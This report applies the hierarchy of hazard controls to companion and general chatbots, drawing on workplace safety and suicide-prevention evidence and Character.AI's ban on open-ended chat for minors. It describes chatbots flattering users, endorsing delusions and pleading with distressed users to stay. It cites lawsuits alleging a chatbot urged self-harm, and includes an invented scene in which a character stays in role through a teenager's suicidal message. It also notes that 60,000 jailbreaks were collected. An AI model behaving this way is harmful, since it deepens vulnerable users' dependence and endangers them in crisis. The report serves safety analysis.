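# The hierarchy of hazard controls applied to harmful chatbot conversations

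## What the hierarchy of controls is and how it maps onto a conversation

The hierarchy of controls ranks measures that can protect people from a hazard. Safety professionals use it to decide what to try first. Measures at the top remove the hazard, while those at the bottom leave it in place and depend on the person at risk to be careful. A hazard is any source of possible harm, so the term covers not only the usual examples of machines, chemicals and noise, but also a chatbot that endorses a user's delusion or keeps a distressed teenager talking until three in the morning.

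This report covers two kinds of chatbot. Companies design or market companion chatbots for friendship, romance or role-play with a persistent character. General chatbots, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are all-purpose assistants that many people also use for emotional support. Both kinds usually run on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. Both also offer open-ended chat, meaning conversation with no fixed task, script or end point.

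### The five levels and the reason for their order

The best-known version of the ranking is the *Hierarchy of Controls* from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the US research institute for workplace safety. It has five levels: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment.

NIOSH's *Hierarchy of Controls Applied to Hearing Loss Control* (2024) applies all five controls to noise. In a workshop with a loud machine, for example, elimination means removing the machine, and substitution means replacing it with a quieter one. Engineering controls leave the loud machine running but put a barrier between it and the workers, such as an insulated room around the machine or a booth around the operator. Administrative controls change how people work. The employer schedules the loud job for hours when few others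 are around, or gives workers shifts on quieter tasks and breaks away from the noise. Protective equipment comes last. Workers wear hearing protection when the other measures cannot bring the noise down to a safe level and it exceeds 85 decibels.

The order reflects how much each level depends on human action. NIOSH says the top three levels control exposures "without significant human interaction". Exposure means a person's contact with the hazard, including who meets it, how often and for how long. An insulated room protects tired and new workers equally well, while earplugs protect only workers who put them in properly every shift. NIOSH also says an effective engineering control should block the hazard at the source, need little action from the user, and be hard for the user to modify or interfere with.

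Elimination and substitution are also the hardest measures to add to an existing process, although they may be the simplest and cheapest at the design stage. A company that adds safeguards to a chatbot with millions of users faces the same difficulty as a factory whose machines are already installed. A substitute can bring its own risks, and NIOSH tells employers to compare these with the old ones before they switch.

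The five-level pyramid is one of several versions. Johnson (2024), in *The Hierarchy of Controls as a Risk Management Tool*, groups warnings, procedures and protective equipment as options that depend on the worker, and ranks them lowest.

### A shorter rule for products

NIOSH writes for workplaces, but writers of product safety standards have a shorter rule that in some ways suits chatbots better. It appears in *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC that is better known as Guide 51. The rule has three steps, in order of priority: inherently safe design, guards and protective devices, and information for end users. Inherently safe design means eliminating a hazard or reducing a risk "by changing the design or operating characteristics" of the product, so it includes both elimination and substitution.

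The justification is similar to the workplace one. Protection built into the product will probably keep working, whereas even well-designed guards can fail and people may not follow instructions. ISO/IEC add that information must not replace the other two steps. The machinery standard ISO 12100 has the same sequence, which *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) illustrates: the designer first avoids sharp edges or limits engine power, then adds technical protection, and then tells the user about the remaining risk. The steps have also reached AI law. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) links the list of risk-management measures in the European Union's draft act to Guide 51.

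Guide 51 also covers risks in the home, which a workplace ranking can overlook. An employer can train workers and require them to wear protective equipment, but nobody can do that in a private home, where ISO/IEC note that people often have less control over risks. They expect designers to plan for "readily predictable human behaviour", including that of children, even when it differs from the intended use. On that principle, a company that sells a homework assistant has to plan for a lonely teenager who talks to it all night.

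### Versions for psychological harm, and an objection to the whole ranking

Safety regulators have already extended the ranking to psychological harm. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's *Hierarchy of Controls* (2026) gives a physical and a psychological example for each of six levels. For psychological hazards, the employer eliminates excessive overtime at the top level, redesigns tasks to make them less demanding lower down, and offers counselling and resilience training at the bottom, where the physical example is protective equipment.

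The Australian state of Victoria has written an altered version of the hierarchy into law. WorkSafe Victoria's *New regulations make psychological health a priority* (2025) announced rules, in force since December 2025, that require employers to control hazards such as bullying, harassment and exposure to traumatic content. Employers may rely on information, instruction or training alone only where no other control is reasonably practicable. Where they combine several controls, training must not be the predominant one. The *VPS employer guide* from VGSO, the state government's solicitors, lists what employers must first consider changing: how they manage work, the equipment, the systems and design of work, and the workplace environment. WorkSafe Victoria's *Psychological health regulations frequently asked questions* explains that the rules use their own categories because the traditional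 hierarchy is less well suited to psychosocial hazards. In neighbouring South Australia, by contrast, employers must apply the traditional hierarchy to these hazards too, according to SafeWork SA's *SWSA guide and tool for psychosocial risk management*.

All these versions rank controls by how reliable each type ought to be, but only measurement can show whether the higher types prevent more harm. *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward* (Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods, 2018) raised this problem for hospitals. It classified 42 safety measures that teams in four NHS hospitals had planned. Thirty-five were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was substitution, so by the ranking's standard the hospitals had chosen mostly weak measures.

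Liberati and colleagues doubted the standard, arguing that it ranks all training at the same level, whether it is a lecture or an immersive group simulation. A measure also has to fit its hazard. Where staff don't know a procedure, teaching them may do more than any piece of equipment. In *The Hierarchy of Controls as an Approach to Visualize the Impact*, Ajslev, Møller and colleagues (2022) used the ranking to score the work of safety coordinators on Danish building sites, but they described the greater effect of the higher levels as a "theoretical assumption". A control's rank is therefore best read as a prediction that evidence about that control can overturn. Some evidence of this kind comes from workplaces and suicide prevention.

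### The hazards, and who is vulnerable to them

In a conversation, the hazard is a way the chatbot behaves. The best documented hazard is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users and validate them even when they are wrong. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* (Hopkins, Modi and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did, even when the actions involved deception or broke the law. The users preferred these replies and trusted them more. For most people the result may be poor judgement in a quarrel, but if someone is losing touch with reality, the chatbot may reinforce the delusion.

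In relationship-seeking behaviour, a chatbot invites attachment by simulating emotion, sharing details of an invented inner life and appearing personally invested in the user. Researchers have tested this behaviour separately in a controlled trial. It can occur without sycophancy, since a character can contradict a user and still plead with them to stay.

Mishandled crises are rarer per conversation but far more serious. According to Hopkins and colleagues, OpenAI has reported that more than 1.2 million ChatGPT users each week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. A chatbot can fail such a person by missing the signs, staying in character, or giving harmful advice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025 after months of separate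 chats in which ChatGPT had mentioned suicide 1,275 times. How much chatbots contributed to such deaths remains uncertain, and Hopkins and colleagues stress that nobody has established a direct causal link.

Unlike the other hazards, sexual role-play with minors has no benefit to weigh against it. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, recommends restricting the riskiest functions by default, with controls that are hard to bypass and do not rely only on the age a user claims. For companion systems, it also recommends escalation when there are signs of grooming, coercion, abuse or self-harm.

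The last hazard is very long sessions, which are the hardest to separate from the others. Hopkins and colleagues also report a four-week experiment with 981 participants, in which those who chose to spend more time with the chatbot were lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more. Because participants set their own hours, loneliness may have led them to use it more. Long sessions still matter because they increase exposure to every other hazard on the list.

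ISO/IEC define a vulnerable consumer as one at greater risk because of age, literacy, physical or mental condition, or inability to get safety information. For chatbots, this covers minors, people in suicidal crisis, and people prone to delusion or dependence. Hopkins and colleagues add isolated older adults. Many young people use these tools. In a US survey, 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21 had used generative AI for mental health advice, and in Australia 79% of children aged 10 to 17 reported having used an AI companion or assistant.

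Which chatbot behaviours are dangerous depends on the user. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that a user vulnerable to psychosis is at risk when the chatbot reinforces unusual beliefs, and a user with insecure attachment is at risk when it deepens emotional dependence. In conversations with simulated users, the risk varied with the combination of user, purpose and chatbot. A control that works for one group may therefore do little for another. A person can also move between groups in a single evening, whereas vulnerability to a hazard like noise rarely changes that quickly.

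### Two tests for placing a control

Researchers have applied parts of the ranking to AI before. Stanley and Lettie (2024), of the US research organisation MITRE, used actual incidents to catalogue risks and interventions for public chatbots. Ziosi and colleagues arranged safety measures for the most capable general-purpose models in an order based on Guide 51, from training data through the model and the surrounding system to the wider ecosystem. They were unsure whether the order holds for AI. Early evidence suggests that filtering the training data, which looks like inherently safe design, can keep a model from learning complex science but fail to remove a simple tendency such as toxicity.

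The full mapping below, from elimination down to warnings, is constructed here from those pieces and the industrial versions. It uses two tests:

- Does the control act on the hazard itself, on the path between the chatbot and the user, or on the user?
- Who has to act, at the moment of danger, for the control to work: nobody, someone other than the user, or the user?

Many controls have several parts, and these can belong to different levels of the hierarchy. In that case, the control's level depends on who has to take the last step before the user is any safer.

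| Level | Acts on | Who must act at the moment of danger | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elimination | The hazard, which is gone | Nobody | No open-ended chat for users under 18 |
| Substitution | The hazard, in a safer version | Nobody | A model retrained to be less sycophantic |
| Engineering guard | The path to the user | Nobody | A classifier that blocks or reroutes a message |
| Administrative control | The path or the user's exposure | A parent, moderator or other third person | Human review of flagged chats |
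| Warning and user training | The user | The user | A label, a break reminder, a school lesson |

Some placements are open to dispute. Applying the NIOSH levels takes judgement even in a hospital. Two researchers sorted the 42 measures for Liberati and colleagues, and they agreed on 85.7% of them before discussing the rest.

Retraining a model counts as substitution because it changes what produces the hazardous behaviour, even though the product keeps its name and interface. In Guide 51's sense, this is a change in "operating characteristics". Ziosi and colleagues instead call measures at the level of the model engineering controls. Their label would put retraining on the same rung as an external filter, but the two fail in different ways, because retraining changes the model's behaviour in every reply while a filter has an effect only when it is triggered. Replacing the chat format is also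 substitution. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) compares five classes of AI system and finds that task-specific tools largely avoid the relational harms of chatbots built on language models.

An external classifier, a separate program that sorts messages into categories such as "possible crisis", is a guard because it acts on the messages between the model and the user without changing the model. It is still a guard if it reroutes a message to a more cautious model, because the original model still answers every message the classifier misses.

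A parental alert is an automatic trigger for an administrative control rather than a guard. Software detects the danger and sends the alert without anyone's help, but the child isn't protected until a parent reads it and acts. *Safety Nudges* (2026), a browser extension, is a warning for the same reason. It automatically passes each chatbot reply to a second language model for a safety judgement and displays a note beneath the reply, but the user has already received the reply and must decide what to make of the note. A crisis referral, a message that directs someone at risk to a helpline or a trusted person, belongs on the same level as a warning, even when it replaces a harmful reply that a guard has just blocked.

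Time limits and age limits can fall on different levels of the hierarchy. Industry treats rest breaks as administrative controls because a supervisor has to arrange them. In software, a timer that closes the session is a guard, while a pop-up that suggests a pause is a warning. An age limit acts as elimination, the strongest control, but only for the users it blocks. If it relies on a birth date that users type in, it works only when children enter their real one. Age prediction, which uses behaviour and account data to estimate whether a user is a minor, doesn't rely on children's honesty but introduces its own errors.

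Warnings are at the bottom of the table, where industry puts protective equipment. Industry usually places labels one level higher. Ajslev and colleagues, for example, count signs, labels, warnings and training as administrative controls, and WorkSafe Saskatchewan ranks "systems that increase awareness", such as alarms and notices, above administrative controls. Warnings are last here for two reasons. First, the nearest thing to protective equipment in a conversation is users' own knowledge and habits, such as knowing that the character is software or stopping at midnight. WorkSafe Saskatchewan's own psychological version of the hierarchy also puts resilience and self-care last. Second, an employer can discipline people who ignore a warning sign in a factory, but nobody is there to enforce a label when someone uses a chatbot at home. Guide 51, written with homes in mind as well as workplaces,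 also puts information for users last.

### One conversation at every level

Mia, an invented fifteen-year-old, opens a companion app at 10 p.m. after a quarrel with her best friend. She talks to Ash, a character she has talked to every day for four months. By 1 a.m. she has written that everyone at school has turned against her. Ash agrees and adds that only Ash has ever understood her. When she writes that she ought to sleep, Ash replies that it will feel lonely without her. A few minutes later she writes that she doesn't see the point of being here any more. Ash stays in character and replies that the two of them are all that matters.

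With elimination, the company offers no open-ended chat to anyone under 18, so Mia never talks to Ash and nobody has to notice a problem at one in the morning. This works only if the company knows that she is fifteen, and even then she may use another company's app instead.

With substitution, Ash runs on a model whose training discourages flattery and claims of feeling. Ash asks what happened with the friend and casts some doubt on the idea that everyone has turned against her. When she wants to sleep, Ash says good night. After her last message, the model ends the role-play, asks her plainly whether she is thinking about suicide, and urges her to wake one of her parents. A more thorough substitute would replace the format, perhaps with a story-writing tool that stops at the end of the chapter.

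With a guard, Ash is unchanged, but a classifier checks each message. For three hours the classifier does nothing, because no single message looks like an emergency. Mia's last message triggers it, and it blocks Ash's reply and sends her a crisis response instead. A timer that closed the app at midnight would have helped earlier. If Mia had worded her last message less directly, the classifier might have missed it, and Ash's reply would have gone through.

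With an administrative control, the same classifier sends an alert to her father, but his phone is charging in the kitchen and he doesn't read it until seven. Had he been awake, he could have gone into her room and sat with her, which no software can do. Liberati and colleagues' objection applies to exactly this kind of measure. It ranks low because the human step so often fails to happen, but it may be worth more than everything above it when that step does happen.

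If warnings are the only control, a line at the foot of the screen tells Mia that Ash is not a real person. She has seen it every day for four months. At midnight a reminder to take a break appeared, and she closed it. Now the screen shows a helpline number, which can help only if Mia, who is fifteen and frightened, reads it, believes it is meant for her, and calls, as some teenagers in her position would.

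A real product would combine several of these controls, as NIOSH recommends for noise. In the same guidance, NIOSH cautions that isolating a noisy machine in a room does nothing about nearby chemicals that also damage hearing. Similarly, a crisis classifier does nothing about a user's growing dependence over four months.

### Where the analogy is weak

A workshop that silences a noisy machine loses nothing it values, but much of what harms people in a companion chatbot is also what they came for. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys, in *Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots*, describe both the reported benefits for loneliness and mental health and the suicides and other serious harms that people have linked to the same systems. The warmth that comforts one user may foster dependence in another, or in the same user a few months later. Eliminating a hazard can therefore also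 remove a benefit, a loss that the industrial ranking leaves out, and the people affected may have few other sources of comfort. Almost nothing is lost by eliminating sexual role-play with minors, but the loss would probably be considerable if a character's friendliness were removed.

Guards on a chatbot are also less reliable than a steel cover over a blade, because a classifier is right only some of the time. Suppose one caught 99% of the people who show explicit signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT in a week. On OpenAI's figure, it would still miss about 12,000 of them, and it would also interrupt an unknown number of people who were writing fiction or having an ordinary bad day. Determined users can get round the model's own training as well. Ziosi and colleagues mention a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on recent models from seven companies. Guide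 51 prefers inherent protection because it is likely to remain effective, but this reason is weaker for a trained model than for a blunt edge. Testing is also harder, because developers mostly evaluate a model's behaviour over short exchanges, while the gravest harms can build up over months.

The last difference is that users choose their exposure. A worker is exposed to the noise by doing the job in a building the employer controls, whereas Mia opens the app herself. She can enter a false birth date, reword a message that the filter blocked, or go to a competitor, and the company that removed Ash can't control what she finds there. Eliminating the hazard from one product may therefore only move the exposure to another. A rule for the whole market comes closer to removing the hazard from her life. Brookings' *From bans to recalls* (2026) argues for treating legislative bans on companion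 bots as product recalls, like those for cars and medicines, partly because a recall system would set one minimum safety standard for every company.

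## Evidence for the ranking from workplaces and suicide prevention

Needlestick injuries offer a test of the ranking because hospitals have tried to control them at more than one level and have counted the injuries that followed. A nurse who pricks a finger on a used needle risks infection with HIV or hepatitis. The World Health Organization estimated in 2003 that almost 3 million of 37 million health workers had had at least one such injury in the previous year.

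### Needlestick injuries in hospitals

Hospitals can train staff to handle and dispose of needles safely, which leaves the needle as dangerous as before. They can also buy safer devices, such as needles with a built-in shield. Tarigan, Cifuentes and colleagues (2015) pooled 17 studies of these measures in *Prevention of Needle-Stick Injuries in Healthcare Facilities*. For each measure, they calculated the ratio of the injury rate with it to the rate without it, so a ratio of 0.66 means 66 injuries where there would otherwise have been 100.

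| Measure | Studies | Ratio (95% confidence interval) | Injuries prevented out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training alone | 6 | 0.66 (0.50–0.89) | 34 (11–50) |
| Safer devices alone | 5 | 0.51 (0.40–0.64) | 49 (36–60) |
| Training and safer devices | 8 | 0.38 (0.28–0.50) | 62 (50–72) |

The number of injuries a hospital could prevent depends on how many it starts with. *Education and training for preventing sharps injuries and splash exposures* (Cheetham, Ngo and colleagues, 2021) reports between 43 and 203 recorded injuries a year per 1,000 workers. At those rates, a hospital with 1,000 workers would prevent roughly 15 to 69 injuries a year with training, 21 to 99 with safer devices, and 27 to 126 with both.

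The hierarchy predicts this order, but the intervals for training and devices overlap, so the difference between them could be small. The results for training also varied far more than chance would explain. The most successful training study had a ratio of 0.41, better than the average for safer devices, which supports Liberati and colleagues' complaint that the ranking treats all training as equal. Safer devices also do not make training redundant. If each measure prevented the same share of injuries whether or not the other was in place, the combined ratio would be 0.66 × 0.51, or about 0.34, which is close to the observed 0.38.

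A bigger problem is that only one of the 17 studies was a randomised trial. Most of the others compared injuries before and after a change, and injuries can fall for other reasons. *Stopping cuts in a grocery store chain*, a NIOSH case study, compared three groups of three stores. The first group gave workers a box cutter with a safety guard and 15 minutes of training, the second gave the training but kept the old cutter, and the third changed nothing. Injury rates fell by 74% with the new cutter, by 45% with training alone and by 44% in the stores that changed nothing. Without the third group, the chain might have concluded that training alone nearly halved injuries. The numbers were small, with only six cuts in the new-cutter stores after the change, but the same error could have inflated the needlestick results for both training and devices.

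In the randomised trial, researchers assigned 23 divisions of a Dutch hospital, with 796 health workers, to a safer needle plus a workshop, the workshop alone, or neither. *Interventions to prevent needle stick injuries among health care workers* reports that the combination reduced self-reported injuries the most. Cheetham and colleagues give a ratio of 0.46 for the workshop alone, but the interval runs from 0.16 to 1.30, so the workshop may have prevented most injuries or none.

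Reviewers with stricter inclusion criteria are also less sure about the devices. In *Devices for preventing percutaneous exposure injuries caused by needles in healthcare personnel*, Reddy, Lavoie and colleagues (2017) found inconsistent effects across 24 studies and judged 20 of them to be at high risk of bias. They caution that bias could also have hidden a real benefit. Intravenous systems with a safety feature that staff had to switch on increased blood splashes by about 60%, while automatic systems showed no such increase.

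That difference between automatic and manual devices tests the reasoning behind the hierarchy more directly than any comparison of devices with training. *Needlestick Injury Rates According to Different Types of Safety-Engineered Devices* (Tosini, Ciotti and colleagues, 2010) followed 61 French hospitals that bought more than 22 million safety devices over two years and recorded 453 injuries with them. Fully automatic devices had the lowest injury rate, followed by semi-automatic ones, and devices with a shield that the worker had to move by hand had the highest. All of these are engineering controls, but injury rates were higher for the devices that required more action from a busy worker holding a used needle.

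### Safety training changes behaviour more than injuries

Training has a better record of changing workers' behaviour than of improving their health. Robson, Stephenson and colleagues (2011), in *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training*, collected 22 randomised trials and kept the sounder ones for their main analysis. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare trials with different scales. The median effect on safe behaviour was 1.09, well above the 0.8 they had set in advance as large. The median effect on health, which covered injuries, illnesses and symptoms, was −0.04, or practically nothing.

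Four of the five trials that supplied health results had also found better behaviour, so the gap between the behaviour and health results is not explained by their coming from different trials. The workers had learned what they were taught and acted on it, at least while someone was measuring, but they were not noticeably healthier. This may be partly because most courses were a single session and most follow-ups came after about six months, a short time in which to detect fewer injuries. Two of the five trials also relied on office workers' own reports of aches. Robson and colleagues still recommend training, but tell employers not to expect large effects on health.

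Any benefit from an awareness campaign may also fade. Adams and Elliott (2006), in *Impact of safety needle devices on occupationally acquired needlestick injuries*, recorded injuries at a Birmingham hospital before, during and after a sharps awareness campaign. The rate fell from 16.9 injuries per 100,000 devices to 13.9 in the campaign year, a drop that could easily be chance, then rose to 20 the following year, when staff had only their standard training.

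*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues, 2022) is the widest test of the hierarchy, reviewing 100 studies from many industries. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other approaches, especially when they worked without a "decision-to-use". Measures aimed at individuals had little or no effect, even when employers combined several, but combinations that included an engineering control had moderate to strong effects. The review concludes that training is essential but ineffective without other efforts.

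These results support a distinction between controls that work by themselves and controls that somebody has to remember, but they provide much less evidence about the five separate levels. Dyreborg and colleagues count elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so their results can't be used to rank the top three levels against each other, and they found only two studies of administrative controls. Elimination is also rare in practice. On the Danish building sites that Ajslev and colleagues observed, safety coordinators put 280 measures in place, and two were eliminations.

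### The Airman's Edge project

The closest precedent for applying the hierarchy to chatbots is a suicide-prevention programme in the US Air Force, where the suicide rate among active-duty members rose from 9.1 per 100,000 in 2001 to 20.5 in 2015. *The Airman's Edge Project* (Baker, Bryan and colleagues, 2021) argues that the armed forces had treated suicide as a problem inside the individual and should treat it more like a workplace injury, by changing the conditions around people at risk.

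Baker and colleagues classify therapy as personal protective equipment, the lowest level. A patient who learns coping skills has to keep using them, perhaps for years, while the debts, conflicts or isolation behind the crisis continue. They put resilience training on the same level, even when whole units attend, because it also tries to toughen the person without changing the source of stress. They conclude that the potential of such programmes is "much more limited than often assumed".

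Baker and colleagues' own programme trains respected members of each unit for three days as peer mentors. The mentors encourage a sense of belonging, which the researchers call an administrative control. They also teach better sleep habits and hand out locking devices for firearms, both of which the researchers call engineering controls. Persuading units that a severely distressed colleague should temporarily lose access to firearms counts as elimination.

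Some of these labels rank a measure higher than it deserves. A talk about sleep works only if the listener goes to bed earlier, so it is training when judged by who must act. A lock protects someone only if the owner uses it. Even the temporary removal of a firearm depends on a colleague who notices the distress and steps in. Chatbot companies face the same temptation to overrate a measure, since calling a reminder a safety feature can make it sound like a guard.

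Crisis response planning has the most impressive result of the programme's measures, although it is one of the lowest-ranked. A person at risk and a helper write down warning signs, ways to cope, reasons for living, and people and services to contact, usually on an index card. Baker and colleagues report that it reduced suicide attempts among military personnel by 76% compared with usual approaches. They still rank it as protective equipment because the stresses in the person's life remain. The trial behind the figure enrolled only 97 soldiers, so the true effect could be a good deal smaller, but the result suggests that low-ranked measures are not always weak.

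The share of at-risk people a measure reaches explains part of the puzzle. Fewer than a quarter of the service members who died by suicide had received outpatient mental health or substance-abuse care in the 90 days before their deaths. A treatment that prevented 76% of deaths among the people it reached, but reached only a quarter of those at risk, would prevent about 19% of deaths overall. A weaker measure that covered everyone could prevent more. This is why Baker and colleagues want peers to teach crisis planning outside clinics. Knowing a measure's rank is therefore not enough to predict how many lives it will save.

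The 2021 paper describes a plan to test the whole programme by introducing it squadron by squadron, in random order, at a base in Missouri. It reports no results, so it is a precedent for the method but not evidence that the method works.

### Removing a hazard from a whole population

The strongest evidence for the top of the hierarchy comes from national changes that made a common means of suicide less dangerous or harder to reach. Researchers call this means restriction. Deaths by that means could fall without reducing the total if people turn to another means (displacement), so studies need to count all suicides.

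Until the 1960s, the gas piped into British homes was toxic. The industry then replaced it with non-toxic gas, mainly for economic reasons. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *The British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, found that suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while rates in most other European countries were rising. Suicides using domestic gas fell from 2,368 to 23, and suicides by all other means rose by 324 over the same period. Even if that whole increase came from people switching methods, it offset only about a seventh of the fall in gas deaths.

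Sri Lanka's government deliberately restricted access to the most toxic pesticides in 1995, when the country's suicide rate had reached 47 per 100,000, and restricted another pesticide in 1998. In *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka*, Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues (2007) report that the rate had halved by 2005, with 19,769 fewer suicides in the decade after 1995 than in the decade before. Trends in unemployment, alcohol misuse, divorce and the civil war did not appear to account for the fall. In *Suicide prevention through means restriction*, Knipe, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied a later round of bans and found that total suicides fell by 21% between 2011 and 2015, while deaths by other means rose only slightly.

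Baker and colleagues cite a narrower case from the Israeli army, where firearm suicides fell by 70% and all suicides by 40% after the army restricted soldiers' access to their service weapons at weekends. The restriction was formally an administrative rule, but it worked by removing the hazard from soldiers' homes and didn't rely on soldiers to make any decision during a crisis.

None of these changes was a randomised experiment, and each country was changing in other ways at the same time. Still, the falls were large, followed the change in the hazard, and appeared in total suicides. This pattern also fits what clinicians know about suicidal crises, which often pass. People who survive one usually do not go on to die by suicide, so a delay or a less dangerous environment can save a life.

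### Training people to notice the danger

Gatekeeper training, by contrast, leaves the environment alone and teaches people in regular contact with a group, such as teachers or officers, to recognise signs of suicide risk, ask about them and refer the person to help. Wyman, Brown and colleagues (2008), in *Randomized trial of a gatekeeper program for suicide prevention*, tested it with staff in 32 American schools. A year later the trained staff knew more and felt more capable, but only those who had already been talking to students about distress reported asking more students about suicide. As in Robson and colleagues' review, training improved the early outcomes more than the later ones.

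In *School-based suicide prevention programmes*, Wasserman, Hoven and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 168 European schools with 11,110 pupils to gatekeeper training for teachers, an awareness programme for pupils, screening by professionals, or a control group given only posters. After a year, gatekeeper training had made no significant difference to suicide attempts. In the schools with the awareness programme, 14 pupils had attempted suicide for the first time, against 34 in the control group, and the odds of an attempt were about half as high.

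The awareness programme belongs at the bottom of the hierarchy, below gatekeeper training, because each pupil has to use what it teaches. Over several weeks, pupils role-played difficult situations and discussed them. The programme and crisis planning together suggest that training can work when people practise for a specific danger they are likely to face.

Larger gatekeeper programmes have also had some success. Godoy Garraza, Walrath and colleagues (2015) compared American counties that received federal money for youth suicide prevention with similar counties that did not. Most of the funded programmes included gatekeeper training. In the year after the training, the funded counties had 4.9 fewer suicide attempts per 1,000 people aged 16 to 23. The difference had disappeared a year later, which suggests that the training has to be repeated, unlike Britain's replacement of its gas, which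 was needed only once.

### What carries over to chatbots

The French finding about needles is the most likely to carry over to chatbots. A person in distress at one in the morning is no more able to operate a safety feature than a nurse in a hurry, so a protection that starts automatically should work better than one the user must find and switch on. The hospital results are also a reason to use more than one level of control. A company that has retrained its model still has reason to offer warnings, and a chatbot literacy lesson might add something to a safer product even if it achieved little alone.

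The large falls in suicide are a less certain guide for chatbots, because the hazards had safer substitutes that did the same job. Natural gas worked as well for cooking as coal gas, and Sri Lankan farmers could use less toxic pesticides. A chatbot's warmth can both comfort users and foster dependence, so counting only the harms prevented by removing it would miss what users lose. The nearest equivalent to natural gas would be a model that still comforts people but doesn't endorse delusions or plead with them to stay. Trials would need to test whether users find it as helpful.

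Displacement is also likely to be greater with chatbots. A teenager who loses one chatbot can open another, whereas nobody in 1970s Britain could order the old gas from another supplier. A fall in harmful conversations on the restricted product would therefore be weak evidence that total harm had fallen. Clarke and Mayhew could check the total number of suicides because England and Wales register every death. No comparable register exists for delusions or dependence linked to chatbots, so researchers would have to follow users, including those who leave the product, and ask how they are doing and what they use instead.

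## Elimination: Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped everyone it identified as under 18 from chatting freely with its characters. This was elimination only for those users, because adults kept the same product. Character.AI is a companion platform where people create characters, talk to them and publish them for others. It had about 20 million monthly users at the time, according to *After teen death lawsuits, Character.AI will restrict chats for under-18 users*.

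### The deaths and lawsuits that came first

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024, minutes after exchanging messages with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company the same year. She alleged that the chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*. Other families claimed that their teenagers had died by suicide or harmed themselves after using the platform, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

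*Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a further suit by two Texas families over children aged 11 and 17. The families alleged that a chatbot had told one child to harm himself and had suggested that killing his parents could be a "reasonable response" to limits on his screen time. Separately, a character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with a journalist after she told it she was a child. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating how chatbots from seven companies, including Character.AI, affected children.

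The company settled several of the families' suits in 2026, as Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*. Garcia's case ended with a settlement and dismissal that October, so no jury decided how much the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death.

### From two hours a day to none

Character.AI announced the ban on 29 October 2025. In a statement quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), it said regulators and news reports had raised questions about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly". This concern explains why the company banned open-ended chat rather than only improving its filters. A filter can block a sexual message or an instruction to self-harm, but it can't prevent a dependence that builds up over months of harmless messages.

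The company offered little evidence for this view. Futurism pointed out that the announcement cited no internal safety research and did not mention the lawsuits. The company therefore imposed the ban as a precaution, under legal and regulatory pressure, without publishing measurements showing that the chat format itself did harm.

Character.AI first limited teenagers to two hours of open-ended chat a day, then lowered the limit until it reached zero on 25 November, 27 days after the announcement. The daily limit was an engineering guard that the company used to phase in elimination. Some of the heaviest users received brief grace periods, according to Particle.news' *Character.AI Finalizes Teen Chat Ban, Launches Guided ‘Stories’ Experience*. Those users had the greatest exposure and probably the strongest attachments, so the extra time prolonged their exposure in order to reduce the risk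 from an abrupt cutoff.

On the day chat ended, the company launched a replacement called Stories, which *Character.AI will offer interactive ‘Stories’ to kids instead of open-ended chat* (Silberling, 2025) describes as interactive fiction featuring users' favourite characters. A teenager picks two or three characters, a genre and a premise, then chooses a path through a branching plot with AI-generated pictures. Teenagers could also still make videos and streams with the characters. This was substitution, because the company kept the characters but changed the format.

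Whether Stories was a good substitute depends on what a teenager had been using chat for. Karandeep Anand, then the chief executive, told *The New York Times* that for teenagers "chatbots are not the way for entertainment", and Stories replaces one kind of entertainment with another. Mia, the invented fifteen-year-old who confides in a character called Ash, could cast Ash as the hero of an adventure, but she would have much less room to tell Ash about the quarrel with her best friend. For teenagers who wanted to be listened to, Stories is therefore not a like-for-like replacement in the way natural gas was in British kitchens.

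### Finding the minors

The ban protects only the minors the company can identify. Anand said that fewer than 10% of users reported being under 18, a figure that excludes children who entered an adult's birth date. To find them, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside verification tools such as Persona, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

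Errors in the age checks matter more than they would for some other controls. If the platform had two million minors and the checks found 90% of them, the other 200,000 would have the same chatbot as before. A model retrained to be less flattering would reach them whatever age they had given. The checks are also unlikely to miss minors at random, since teenagers who are deeply attached to a character have the strongest reason to pass as adults.

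Meetali Jain, a lawyer for several of the families, called the ban a "good first step" but told Nolan that the company had not explained how it would verify ages or protect users' privacy while doing so. Jain also objected that the ban left in place design features that foster dependence in adults as well as children. About nine in ten users said they were adults, and some of them were surely suicidal, isolated or prone to delusion. Mia could also return to an unchanged Ash once she turned eighteen.

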